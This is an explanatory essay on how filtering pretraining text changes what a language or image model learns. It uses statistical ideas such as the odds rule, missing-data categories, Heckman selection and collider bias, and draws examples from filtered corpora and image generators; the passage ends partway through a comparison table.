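# What removing content from training data does to a model's picture of the world

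## How training text is filtered and what a model learns from the remainder

Pretraining data filtering means removing selected text or images from the data a developer uses to train an AI model. Developers do it to keep out insults, pornography, technical knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, pirated books, personal information, and a great deal of badly written text. A model trained on the remaining selection learns its statistics, which may differ from those of the original data and even more from those of the world.

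### From prediction to frequencies

A large language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Pretraining is the first stage of building such a model, and often the most demanding in computation and data, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The developer runs the model over a corpus, a very large body of text, and keeps adjusting its internal parameters so that the tokens that actually came next receive higher probabilities. Training minimises the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over the corpus.

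Minimising this loss pushes the model's probabilities towards the corpus's frequencies. Suppose the words "the test came back" occur many times in a corpus, followed by "negative" in 90% of cases and "positive" in 10%. A model that gives "negative" a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.325 at that point (in natural logarithms). A model that hedges at 0.5 has a loss of 0.693, and one that overcommits at 0.99 has a loss of 0.470. No value does better than 0.9. In general, if $q$ is the distribution of next tokens in the corpus and $p$ is the model's distribution,

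$$-\sum_x q(x)\log p(x) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The first term on the right, the entropy of $q$, depends only on the corpus, so training cannot change it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $p$ is from $q$. It is never negative, and is zero only when the two are identical. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) use the same split to reason that a model of unlimited capacity, trained on a filtered corpus, would reproduce that corpus's distribution. If a filter deletes half of the passages in which the test came back positive, the probability of "negative" that minimizes the loss rises from 0.9 to about 0.947, and nothing in the training signal shows that the new number is wrong.

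Real models only approximate this ideal. Most long passages of text occur only once, so a model has to generalise from similar ones, and experiments are needed to show how it does so.

In post-training, which follows pretraining, the developer turns the raw predictor into an assistant and shapes its behavior, for instance by teaching it to decline certain requests. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Outsiders can also fine-tune a model if they have its parameters. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse safety methods, adds a third layer of control, the policies and guardrails that operate while people use the model. Unlike the later layers, filtering acts before the model has learned anything. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the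 usual argument for filtering, which is that removing a capability from a pretrained model is extremely hard and users can often recover what post-training has suppressed.

### Five kinds of filter

In *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024) describe every data selection method as having two parts, a function that scores each item and a rule that turns the score into a decision. In filtering, the decision is whether to keep or delete the item. The score can be as crude as whether the item contains a forbidden word.

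The crudest filters compare each page's web address with a list, such as the UT1 blacklist, and drop everything from listed sites without examining the text. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers used this method for both FineWeb, a public web corpus, and the training data for Meta's Llama 3. The method probably reduces pornography, but it removes little of the abuse scattered across ordinary sites.

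Word-list filters check the text itself, but only for single words. The filter for C4, a web corpus used to train several well-known models, deleted any document containing any entry from a public list of obscene words, regardless of context. Arnett and colleagues found that one word on such lists appeared often in a collection of historical newspapers, where it always meant a female dog or other animal.

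A toxicity classifier is a small model, trained on labelled examples, that estimates how rude, hateful or explicit a passage is. The developers of Dolma, an open corpus, used two, one for hate and one for sexual or otherwise unsafe material. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) replicated the hate filter by flagging every sentence that the classifier labelled as hate speech. Classifiers also make mistakes. The one that Arnett and colleagues tried on old public-domain texts tended to give higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters and overreacted to words like "army" and "fear".

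Developers use quality classifiers to filter out poor writing rather than harmful content. They choose a small set of admired text, such as Wikipedia articles or good answers to questions, and train a classifier to distinguish it from the raw crawl. They then rank every document by its score and keep the top fraction, say 10%. An ideal classifier of this type ranks documents by their probability in the admired set divided by their probability in the crawl. Nait Saada and colleagues point out that a document can therefore score higher by being unusual on the web as well as by resembling the admired text.

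The last kind of filter targets a subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. They used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 relevant papers, refined the result to a blocklist of 6,178 terms, and flagged any document that contained two or more of them. The stricter version of their filter removed every flagged document. In the milder version, used for the final phase of pretraining, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept some. Blocklists suit particular facts and events, while trained classifiers, according to *Position*, can remove more abstract things, including viewpoints.

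Filters for training text vary widely in how much they remove. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied seven of them to samples of a 2024 web crawl and counted how many mentions of real people each one removed. The toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1% of mentions in every group the study tracked. A quality classifier modelled on pages that Reddit users recommended removed between 33% and 45%. The filter that alters a corpus most may therefore be one that is not usually considered a safety measure.

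### Thresholds

Most classifiers output a number for each item, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the filter removes it. Recall is the share of unwanted items that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed items that were unwanted. Lowering the threshold removes more unwanted text but also more harmless text, so recall rises and precision usually falls.

The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* strongly favours recall over precision. It caught 98% of the target documents in two tests, but only 58% of the documents it flagged in one test and 44% in the other were targets. The 44% figure overstates precision on the open web, because about a third of the documents in that test were targets and they are much rarer online. O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model label about 75,000 web pages that the blocklist had flagged. The model classed some 8,500 of them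 as real targets, which puts precision on ordinary web pages nearer 11%. The classifier that reviewed flagged documents was also strict. Its threshold was 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it removed a document if any part scored barely above zero.

O'Brien and colleagues write that they erred on the side of over-filtering to minimise missed documents. Losing a harmless page about cell biology matters little because a corpus of 410 million documents contains many near-substitutes, but a capable model might learn a dangerous fact from the few pages that the filter misses. Rathi and Radford argue that an aggressive filter removes nearly all of the unwanted material and most of the related harmless material, but a large enough model can relearn the harmless part from what is left. They tested this by varying the threshold so that the filter removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. More aggressive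 settings gave a better trade-off as models grew, though they also made the models worse at everything to some degree. The argument assumes that the wrongly deleted text is replaceable, which seems plausible for general biology but much less so for a dialect or a community whose writing is scarce.

Precision and recall also depend on the test set. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built several classifiers to detect text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). The one that did best on synthetic test documents did not help when they added it to the real filter as a second stage. They suggest this is because real training documents do not look like the synthetic ones.

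### Deleting documents and deleting tokens

All the filters above remove whole documents or whole sentences. When the unwanted part is only a phrase in a long page, this throws out harmless text with it. These filters can also miss short fragments, which are enough to teach a model something. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, learned basic French from occasional bits of French in English documents.

Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens, using a classifier that considers the context on both sides because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. They test two methods. Loss masking leaves the flagged tokens in the text as context but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so the model doesn't get the original even as context. In their experiments, deleting medical tokens suppressed the model's knowledge of medicine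 as thoroughly as deleting whole documents, with less damage to its knowledge of related biology.

Deleting a document removes the targeted passage along with the text around it, and leaves no sign that the document existed. Token deletion keeps the surrounding text, so a model may be trained on many sentences that lead up to a drug's name without ever being trained to predict the name. If the name is removed, the text also contains a visible marker where it was.

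### What developers disclose

Little of this detail is public for the models people use. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 review by the governance research group GovAI, lists pretraining filtering as one of five current safeguard practices, and Rathi and Radford write that most leading laboratories do some basic form of it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, is among the fuller accounts. It describes more than 10 trillion tokens of text "curated and filtered for quality and safety", and the use of a US government list of piracy sites as a signal for excluding websites. The measures it lists against illegal content may include keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. It doesn't give thresholds or how much was removed.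 The training data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering, and the only purpose it gives is to reduce personal information. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 mentions several cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification".

Developers have become less open about how they filter training text. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found three rough periods. Early models such as BERT learned from Wikipedia and books with no filter for harm. Corpora like C4 followed, released in both filtered and unfiltered versions. More recent reports tend to describe filtering in a generic sentence or two and withhold the code. The detailed numbers come from research projects, such as those of O'Brien, Chen and Rathi, and we can only guess how closely any commercial filter resembles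 theirs.

### Testing what a model learned

A model's "picture of the world" can mean several things, which a filter may affect unequally. It can mean the probability the model assigns to an event, a word or a kind of person in a given setting. It can also mean the concepts the model can recognise and discuss, such as whether it can identify a message as a threat or explain what a slur means. A third meaning is the model's confidence, which is separate from how much it has learned. A model that has learned little about a subject may express suitable doubt or answer as if it were sure.

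Counting what a filter removed from a corpus doesn't show what a model learns from the remainder. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that a common word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men, while the Reddit-based quality filter removed a larger share of mentions of men. They trained no models, so it remains unknown whether, or how much, either filter changes a model's expectations about women. A small amount of text can have a large effect, as when GPT-2 learned some French from a tiny share of its corpus. Selecting for a kind of text can also make a model worse at predicting it. Nait Saada and colleagues found that, for some sets of high-quality reference text, models trained only on the documents a quality classifier scored highest predicted the reference text less well than models trained on the unfiltered crawl.

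To test a filter directly, a researcher trains a matched pair of models in the same way, except that only one model's training text is filtered. Any difference between them beyond the ordinary variation between training runs is the effect of the filter. Comparing two released models can't isolate this effect, because they also differ in size, sources and post-training.

Deletion shrinks the corpus, so even a good comparison between filtered and unfiltered models requires choosing what replaces the deleted text. Chen and colleagues drew the filtered corpus from a larger initial pool, so that both models trained on the same number of examples. O'Brien and colleagues trained both models on 550 billion tokens, repeating some documents for the filtered one. For their milder filter, they filled the gap in the final phase with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the second classifier had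 cleared, to keep the amount of science about equal. Each comparison therefore measures the combined effect of a deletion and its replacement, and the same filter could look more or less damaging with a different replacement.

Pairs of models are also expensive to train. A computing contract of 476,000 US dollars covered the pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance*, whose models had 6.9 billion parameters and were never meant to compete with the best of their size. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls such experiments expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback. Rathi and Radford could not afford models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they stopped at 1.8 billion parameters and removed medical text as a stand-in for dangerous content.

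## Filtering as selection: which removals bias the remaining text

Training matched pairs of models is expensive, so it helps to work out beforehand which filters should shift a model's expectations and which should only leave it with less evidence. Statisticians have studied the same problem for decades, because some people don't answer surveys and some patients drop out of trials. Much of their theory applies to training text.

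### The odds rule

Let $p(x)$ be the share of the original corpus that consists of items of kind $x$, and let $P(\text{kept}\mid x)$ be the retention rate, the share of those items that the filter keeps. Bayes' rule then gives the kept distribution, which is the make-up of the text that remains:

$$p(x\mid\text{kept})=\frac{p(x)\,P(\text{kept}\mid x)}{P(\text{kept})}$$

The denominator is the share of the whole corpus that the filter keeps. A kind of item becomes more common if its retention rate is above this average, and less common if it is below. To compare two outcomes, $a$ and $b$, write the formula for each and divide one by the other. The denominators cancel:

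$$\frac{p(a\mid\text{kept})}{p(b\mid\text{kept})}=\frac{p(a)}{p(b)}\times\frac{P(\text{kept}\mid a)}{P(\text{kept}\mid b)}$$

So the odds of $a$ against $b$ among kept items are the original odds times the ratio of $a$'s retention rate to $b$'s. In the earlier example of test results, the odds of "negative" against "positive" were nine to one. Deleting half of the positive passages doubles the odds to eighteen to one, which corresponds to the probability of 0.947 given there.

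The shift in the odds depends only on the ratio of the retention rates. A filter that keeps 90% of one kind of text and 45% of another shifts the odds by the same factor as one that keeps 2% and 1%. The size of the corpus has no effect, so collecting more text and filtering it the same way doesn't undo the shift.

UK Biobank, a health study that recruited about 500,000 people aged 40 to 69, had this problem with people instead of documents. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) reports that 11% of its participants smoked, against 19% of the general population. The odds of smoking were therefore 1.90 times as high in the population as in the study. If the people invited smoked at the national rate, the odds rule implies that non-smokers were 1.9 times as likely as smokers to take part. About 5% of those invited joined, which works out to roughly 3% of smokers and 5.5% of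 non-smokers. With half a million participants, the study's estimate of the smoking rate is very precise, but it is eight percentage points too low.

### Thinning and tilting

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 accounts of patients who took two drugs that interact badly, and the patient died in 100 of them. A filter against distressing content deletes 80% of the fatal accounts and 10% of the others, leaving 20 fatal accounts among 830. The apparent fatality rate falls from 10% to 2.4%. If the developer instead wants the model to know less about these drugs and deletes 80% of all the accounts, regardless of whether the patient died, 20 fatal accounts remain among 200, and the rate is still 10%.

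Both filters leave the same number of deaths but different numbers of survivors. If we treat the accounts as random draws, the standard error of the estimated rate is 0.9 percentage points with all 1,000 accounts and 2.1 points with the 200 that the subject filter leaves. After the distress filter it is only 0.5 points, but the estimate itself is 7.6 points too low. Selection on outcome biases the estimate, whereas selection on subject only makes it less precise. The bias is harder to notice because, in this case, the wrong estimate looks more precise than the right one did.

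Selection on outcome often happens before any developer builds a filter. Journals publish successful experiments more readily than failed ones, and *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that a model trained mostly on this literature will inherit a picture of science in which most experiments succeed. As evidence, it cites work in chemistry by Toniato and colleagues, who improved a language model's predictions by adding failed reactions to its training data. This shows that the missing failures carried useful information, but not that the model had previously overestimated how often reactions work. Financial datasets have a similar gap. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) describes how they silently drop firms that failed or left the stock exchange, so a model trained on them gets too few examples of companies in a crisis.

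### Mixed cases

Few real filters select purely on subject or purely on outcome, and the same filter can do either depending on the question. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 accounts of a dangerous drug interaction, 100 of them fatal, and 1,000 accounts of a milder one, 10 of them fatal. Overall, 5.5% of the accounts are fatal. If a subject filter deletes 80% of the accounts of the dangerous interaction, regardless of outcome, and none of the others, 30 of the remaining 1,200 are fatal, or 2.5%. The fatality rate for each interaction is unchanged, but drug interactions in general now look less than half as deadly. The dangerous interaction also falls from half of all accounts to a sixth, so a model could learn how often it kills while underestimating how often it happens. Developers usually choose a subject for deletion because it is more dangerous than related subjects, so I expect safety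 filters that target a subject to normally produce this pattern.

A filter that deletes nearly everything on a subject can bias the remaining text even if its designers never considered outcomes, because small differences in deletion rates can greatly change the proportions of what remains. Suppose 100 of 1,000 accounts describe fatal cases, and a filter deletes 98% of those and 95% of the others, perhaps because reports of fatal cases are longer and more technical and contain more blocklisted terms. Only 2 of the remaining 47 accounts are fatal, so the rate falls from 10% to 4.3%. A light filter with the same three-point gap, deleting 5% of the fatal accounts and 2% of the others, leaves a rate of 9.7%. The bias depends on the ratio of the retention rates, which is 2% to 5% for the strict filter and 95% to 98% for the light one.

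If a filter deletes every fatal account, the apparent fatality rate is zero, and reweighting the kept items can't recover the true rate because no fatal accounts remain. If the filter deletes every account of the interaction, the odds rule gives zero divided by zero, and the kept text contains no fatality rate for the interaction.

Many filters select on style rather than on subject or outcome, but style may be related to both. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes CCNet, a subset of a public web crawl. Its makers scored each document with a small language model fitted to Wikipedia and dropped those with a low probability, so the text they kept resembles Wikipedia. Suppose a filter of this type is applied to the 1,000 drug accounts, some from medical journals and the rest from patient forums. It keeps 90% of the journal accounts and 20%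 of the forum accounts, regardless of whether anyone died.

| Source | Fatal / other, before | Fatal / other, after | Fatal share, before | Fatal share, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journals | 70 / 90 | 63 / 81 | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Forums | 30 / 810 | 6 / 162 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Both | 100 / 900 | 69 / 243 | 10.0% | 22.1% |

The overall fatality rate in the remaining text more than doubles because journals are more likely than forums to report deaths, but the rate within each source stays the same. A model that can distinguish journal prose from forum prose could therefore give the right probabilities in either style and still be wrong when the style is unclear.

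*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives two more examples of curation that can introduce selection bias. Toxicity filters may remove a disproportionate amount of text in dialect, and deduplication, the removal of repeated text, may change how often a fact appears. In the drug example, if newspapers had printed every death five times, deduplication would keep 20 of the 100 fatal accounts and all 900 of the others, for a rate of 2.2%. This change might be an improvement, since the 100 fatal accounts would describe only 20 deaths.

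### Selection one token at a time

Applying Bayes' rule to a model's next-token probabilities gives

$$p(\text{next}\mid\text{text so far, kept})=p(\text{next}\mid\text{text so far})\times\frac{P(\text{kept}\mid\text{text so far, next})}{P(\text{kept}\mid\text{text so far})}$$

If the text so far already determines how likely the filter is to keep the document, filtering does not change the probabilities of what comes next. Suppose a filter randomly deletes four in five of the documents whose first line names a certain drug. The text after that first line keeps its original statistics, but the model has fewer examples to learn from.

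Most filters, however, keep or delete whole documents, so later text affects whether earlier text survives. For example, if a word-list filter deletes every page containing a certain insult, the insult never appears in the kept text. The words that tend to lead up to it also become rarer, because the filter deletes many of the pages on which they appear.

Loss masking, which leaves flagged tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them, should confine the bias to fewer positions. At the position of a flagged token, the model learns only from documents in which the next token was not flagged, so the bias there can be severe.

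### When selection is ignorable

The standard vocabulary for missing data goes back to Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, which set out when an analyst can safely ignore the process that caused the gaps. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains the usual three categories with a weighing scale:

- Data are missing completely at random if every case has the same chance of being missing. The scale's batteries run out, and some weights go unrecorded by bad luck.
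- Data are missing at random if the chance is the same within groups that the observed data define. The scale fails more often on soft surfaces than on hard ones, but someone noted the surface each time.
- Data are missing not at random if neither condition holds. The scale fails more often for heavy objects, so the weight itself affects whether anyone records it.

The name "missing at random" is misleading, because such data may be missing in a highly systematic way. The term means that the pattern of missing values doesn't depend on the hidden values once the analyst has taken the visible ones into account. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) define this formally in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*. Let $y$ be all the values, seen and unseen, let $m$ be the pattern of what is missing, and let $g(m\mid y)$ be the probability of that pattern under the analyst's model. The data are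 missing at random if $g(m\mid y)=g(m\mid y^*)$ for any two sets of values $y$ and $y^*$ that agree on everything observed. They are missing completely at random if the equality holds for every $y$ and $y^*$.

Seaman and colleagues also found that statisticians have used these terms inconsistently. Rubin's definition required the equality only for the pattern of gaps that actually occurred. Most later authors have required it for every pattern that could have occurred, and several cited Rubin for this stricter version. Rubin's 1976 paper doesn't contain the phrase "missing completely at random".

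Selection is ignorable when an analyst can leave it out of the calculation and still get a valid answer. Rubin showed that this holds for likelihood-based inference, including Bayesian inference, if the data are missing at random and the parameters that govern which data are missing are distinct from those the analyst wants to estimate. Seaman and colleagues warn that practitioners may take "ignorable" as permission to forget that anything is missing. In the drug example, the filter that deletes 80% of accounts regardless of outcome is ignorable for estimating the fatality rate, but it still more than doubles the estimate's standard error.

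These missing-data categories assume a table with some blank cells, so they fit whole-document deletion awkwardly. Deleting a document leaves its whole row blank. Data are missing at random when the chance of being missing depends only on observed values, but a fully deleted document has none. So unless the developer records something about each deleted document, such as its web address, deletion is missing at random only if every document has the same chance of being deleted, whatever it contains. That is the definition of missing completely at random, and no useful filter meets it.

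Even a filter that biases the remaining text can leave some estimates unbiased. The style filter in the table above badly biases the overall fatality rate but leaves the rates within journals and within forums unbiased. It therefore makes little sense to call a filter ignorable without saying for which question.

### What the model cannot count

Economists met the problem in studies of women's wages. An economist can observe the wage of a woman who works, but not the wage that a woman who stays at home would have earned. In the 1970s James Heckman proposed a model with two equations, one for the quantity of interest and one for whether anyone observes it:

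$$y=w\beta+u,\qquad y\text{ is observed only if }z\gamma+v\ge 0$$

Here $y$ is the wage, $w$ and $z$ are measured characteristics of the person, and $u$ and $v$ stand for everything unmeasured. If $u$ and $v$ are unrelated, selection does no harm to the wage equation. If they are related, and both follow a normal distribution, the average observed wage is

$$E[y\mid w,z,\text{observed}]=w\beta+\rho\sigma\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\phi(z\gamma)}{\Phi(z\gamma)}$$

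where $\rho$ is the correlation between $u$ and $v$, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $u$, $v$ has a standard deviation of 1, and $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. $\Phi(z\gamma)$ is the probability of observing the case. An analyst who leaves out the last term will misread the data. Having children, for instance, may affect whether a woman works without affecting what an employer would pay her, and yet children can appear to influence wages in a sample of working women.

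The term $\lambda$ grows as selection becomes harsher. It is about 0.03 when 99% of cases are observed, 0.80 when half are, and 1.75 when 10% are. As a rough illustration, suppose a quality filter keeps only the highest-scoring tenth of a crawl. Any trait with a correlation of 0.5 with the quality score will average nearly 0.9 standard deviations higher in the kept text than in the crawl, if the trait and the score are both normally distributed. The trait could be formality, length or the writer's education, and the shift occurs even if the filter's designers never considered it.

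Heckman's correction estimates $\lambda$ for each person and adds it to the wage equation as another variable. The economist needs data on the women who don't work, since the first step is to estimate how likely each person was to be observed. In a censored sample like this one, some values are hidden, but the analyst knows that the cases exist. In a truncated sample the missing cases leave no record, so the analyst can't estimate the chance of selection from the sample itself. Insurance claims data can be truncated from below, because the insurer never learns of losses smaller than the policyholder's deductible, and censored from above, because for losses over the policy's limit the insurer knows only that the limit was reached.

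A developer who logs what a filter deletes has at least a censored sample and can go back and read the deleted text, but the model is trained on a truncated one. The 830 remaining drug accounts contain no sign that there were once 1,000, or that nearly half of the missing ones described deaths. Replacing deleted tokens with a placeholder brings the model's sample closer to a censored one because it marks the gaps.

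### False associations

Selection can also create a link between two unrelated traits. Suppose a set of 1,000 documents contains 250 that are polite and expert, 250 polite and inexpert, 250 rude and expert, and 250 rude and inexpert, so rudeness and expertise are unrelated. If a filter removes the documents that are both rude and inexpert, all the remaining rude documents are expert, while only half of the polite ones are. A model trained on what remains would learn that rudeness is a sign of expertise.

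Statisticians call this collider bias, or Berkson's paradox after Joseph Berkson, who described it in hospital data in 1946. A collider is anything that two separate causes influence. Here, it is whether the filter keeps a document. Munafò and colleagues illustrate the bias with two coins and a bell that rings whenever at least one lands heads. The coins are independent, but anyone who hears the bell and sees that one coin landed tails knows the other landed heads.

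Applying the odds rule twice shows when such a link appears. The odds ratio, which measures association, is the odds of being expert among rude documents divided by the odds of being expert among polite ones. Write $r$ for each retention rate, with a first subscript of 1 for rude and a second of 1 for expert:

$$\text{OR}_{\text{kept}}=\text{OR}\times\frac{r_{11}\,r_{00}}{r_{10}\,r_{01}}$$

Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025) prove a general form of this result in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, which also covers traits that vary by degree and outcomes that are counts or continuous measurements. The fraction equals one if rudeness and inexpertness each multiply the retention rate by a fixed factor. Suppose one filter deletes half of all rude documents and another, working independently, deletes half of all inexpert ones. This leaves 250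 polite expert documents, 125 polite inexpert, 125 rude expert and about 62 rude inexpert. Two thirds of both the polite and the rude documents are expert, so no false link between tone and expertise appears.

Several separate filters, each sensitive to one trait, are less likely to create false links between traits than a single filter that lets one good quality make up for the lack of another. A developer who wanted to delete ordinary abuse but keep blunt technical forums might well build the single filter.

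The same formula shows that filtering on outcome alone leaves the odds ratio unchanged. Suppose the drug interaction kills 20% of elderly patients and 5% of younger ones, and the distress filter keeps 20% of fatal accounts and 90% of others, whatever the patient's age. The apparent death rates fall to 5.3% and 1.2%, narrowing the gap from 15 percentage points to about 4, but the odds ratio between old and young stays at 4.75. Epidemiologists rely on this in case-control studies, which deliberately recruit far more sick people than a random sample would contain. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* explains that cohort studies sample people by exposure, while case-control studies sample them by outcome. A case-control study can therefore measure how strongly an exposure is associated with a disease, but not how common the disease is. Similarly,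 a model trained on a corpus filtered by outcome may learn the right risk factors but the wrong base rate. Gkatzionis and colleagues point out that the ratio of the two probabilities is not preserved in the same way, and in this example it rises from 4 to about 4.6.

Munafò and colleagues give two examples of how large these false associations can be. The first compares mothers in a British birth cohort with a subgroup chosen because their DNA samples were available. In the full cohort, a genetic score for smoking had no link with having a degree (an odds ratio of 1.01 among 7,046 women). In the subgroup of 791, the odds ratio was 1.20, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.41. Smokers were less likely to be in the subgroup and graduates more likely, so collider bias is a reasonable explanation, although the interval is close enough to 1 that the result could be due to chance. The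 second example is a set of simulations loosely based on UK Biobank. Even the strongest selection they tried produced a false coefficient of only -0.008, on a scale where both variables have a standard deviation of 1. With half a million people, that was enough to produce a false positive in all 100 simulated studies. Training corpora contain far more documents, so a model could pick up associations too weak for an ordinary study to detect.

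### Where the comparison with surveys strains

A survey statistician usually wants to estimate one number about a defined population. A language model's training text is not drawn from a defined population, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* notes that a web crawl is not even a random sample of the internet. The model also estimates an enormous number of probabilities with one shared set of parameters, so what it learns about one subject affects its predictions about others.

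*Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022) provides the nearest evidence on how selecting text about one subject affects a model's predictions about another. It tested BERT and RoBERTa, two older models that fill in blanked-out words, on sentences about nobody in particular, such as a blank followed by "was a teenager, in 1953". About half of all teenagers are girls in any year, but the probability the models gave to female pronouns rose with the date between 1801 and 2011, with a correlation above 0.75. McMilin attributes this to collider bias. In this explanation, a person's sex and the period they lived in both affected their access to resources, and people with access were more likely to have a Wikipedia biography. Sex and date therefore became linked among the biographies, and the models applied that link to anonymous teenagers.

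The experiment had no matched pair, and old texts of every sort mention men more often, so the experiment can't show that selection into Wikipedia was the cause. A comparison of BERT and RoBERTa gives that explanation some support. RoBERTa's training data, unlike BERT's, included web pages that Reddit users had shared. When the sentences contained the names of Reddit forums instead of dates, the link between forum and gender was five to ten times weaker in BERT than in RoBERTa. But the two models differ in other ways, and McMilin asks for more robust tests. McMilin's follow-up paper, *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (2022), shows that the bias can grow when a task is underspecified, meaning the prompt leaves several answers equally plausible.

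Even a filter that ignores outcomes can bias a model's estimates, because models generalise from similar subjects. Suppose 10% of the accounts of the dangerous drug interaction report a death, both before and after filtering, while related interactions kill 2% of patients. A simple estimator combines the real accounts with 100 imaginary ones at the 2% rate. It puts the dangerous interaction's fatality rate at 9.3% with all 1,000 real accounts, 7.3% with the 200 that the subject filter leaves, and 3.3% with only 20. Language models don't use this formula, but they do fill gaps in one subject from similar ones, and developers tend to delete subjects that are more dangerous than related ones.

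Generalisation can also reduce the bias, because a document can state an overall rate, whereas people who answer a survey can usually report only on themselves. A pharmacology textbook might state that the interaction is fatal in one case out of ten, and a filter against distressing stories would probably keep that sentence. It could do more to correct the model's estimate than hundreds of individual accounts.

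## Shifts in learned frequencies

### A matched pair of image generators

The clearest evidence that a filter can change what a model treats as common comes from image generators. In 2022 OpenAI described using classifiers to remove sexual and violent pictures from the training data for DALL·E 2, a model that generates images from written descriptions. The data came from a collection of hundreds of millions of captioned images. To check the filters' effect, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with identical settings, one on the full collection and one on the filtered version. The filtered model generally produced less explicit material, but it also favoured men more strongly. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost only men.

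OpenAI also measured how filtering changed the corpus. The filters used only the images, so the captions provided a separate record of what had been removed. The frequency of the word "woman" in the captions fell by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. By the odds rule, this multiplies the odds of "man" against "woman" by 0.94/0.86, an increase of about 9%.

That is a small shift. It would raise the share of men in a model's pictures of chief executives from 80% to 81%. OpenAI published no counts for the prompt, but "almost exclusively" suggests something like 95%, and a rise from 80% to 95% is nearly a fivefold increase in the odds. So the overall change in word counts can't explain the pictures by itself. Among images that resemble business portraits, the filters may have removed a larger share of those showing women. The model may also have exaggerated a modest imbalance, because developers usually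 run such generators with guidance, a setting that makes images match the prompt more closely but vary less, and so favours the most typical image. Chance could have contributed too, since OpenAI describes its first observations of the two models' pictures as anecdotal.

OpenAI suggested two reasons why the filters removed more images of women. The original collection may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, in which case even a perfect classifier would delete more images of women. Or the classifiers may have been biased and flagged harmless pictures of women too readily. A better classifier would fix only the second problem. OpenAI did not say how much each contributed. It reported that the filters removed roughly 5% of the dataset and that most of those images broke no rule, because it had set the thresholds to catch nearly all the bad ones. These mistaken deletions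 would not have created a gap if they had affected men and women equally. To find out where the gap came from, someone would have to label a sample of the deleted images by hand and compare how often men and women appeared, separately for the correct and the mistaken deletions.

OpenAI countered most of the measured shift by giving more weight to some of the remaining images. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) repeats both explanations and reports that, for this next model, the company relaxed its broad filters for sex and violence and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation. According to the card, these changes enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women. That would make sense if mistaken or borderline deletions had caused part of the gap, but the card gives no figures and describes no matched pair. It also reports that people in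 images from an early trial of DALL·E 3 were mostly white, young and female. Filtering women out of the corpus is evidently only one of several influences on how often a finished system draws them.

### Counting people before and after filtering

For text, the most detailed recent counts describe only the corpus. To compare seven filters, Stranisci and Hardmeier drew five samples of about 103,000 English web pages each and matched the names in them to a database of 10.8 million people. On average, a sample mentioned Western men 85,276 times and Western women 22,185 times. People whom the study classed as post-colonial, by birthplace or ethnic group, were mentioned less often, with 15,272 mentions of men and 5,292 of women.

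All five harm filters (two word lists and three toxicity classifiers) removed mentions of Western women at a higher rate than mentions of Western men. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that such filters systematically worsen the underrepresentation of women, but the odds rule shows that the effects are small. The list of obscene words lowers women's share of Western mentions from 20.6% to 20.3%. The two quality classifiers have the opposite effect, and the one modelled on pages that Reddit users recommended raises women's share to 23.9%. The benchmark probably understates the effect of the obscene-word list, because the list removed only single sentences there but whole pages when C4 was made.

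Quality filters can also favour men. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) examined a filter from DataComp, a public benchmark for building collections of captioned images. The filter uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption fits a picture, and keeps the best-matching 30% of pairs. Hong and colleagues ran commercial face-analysis software on a sample and counted only the roughly 11,000 pictures that showed exactly one face. The software labelled 42.1% more faces male than female before filtering, and 63.9% more after.

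The table compares these filters on one scale. The first row is based on words in captions, the next four on mentions of Western people by name, and the last on faces, with retention rates calculated from the published surpluses.

| Filter | Men kept | Women kept | Odds of a man against a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual and violent images | 94% | 86% | up 9% |
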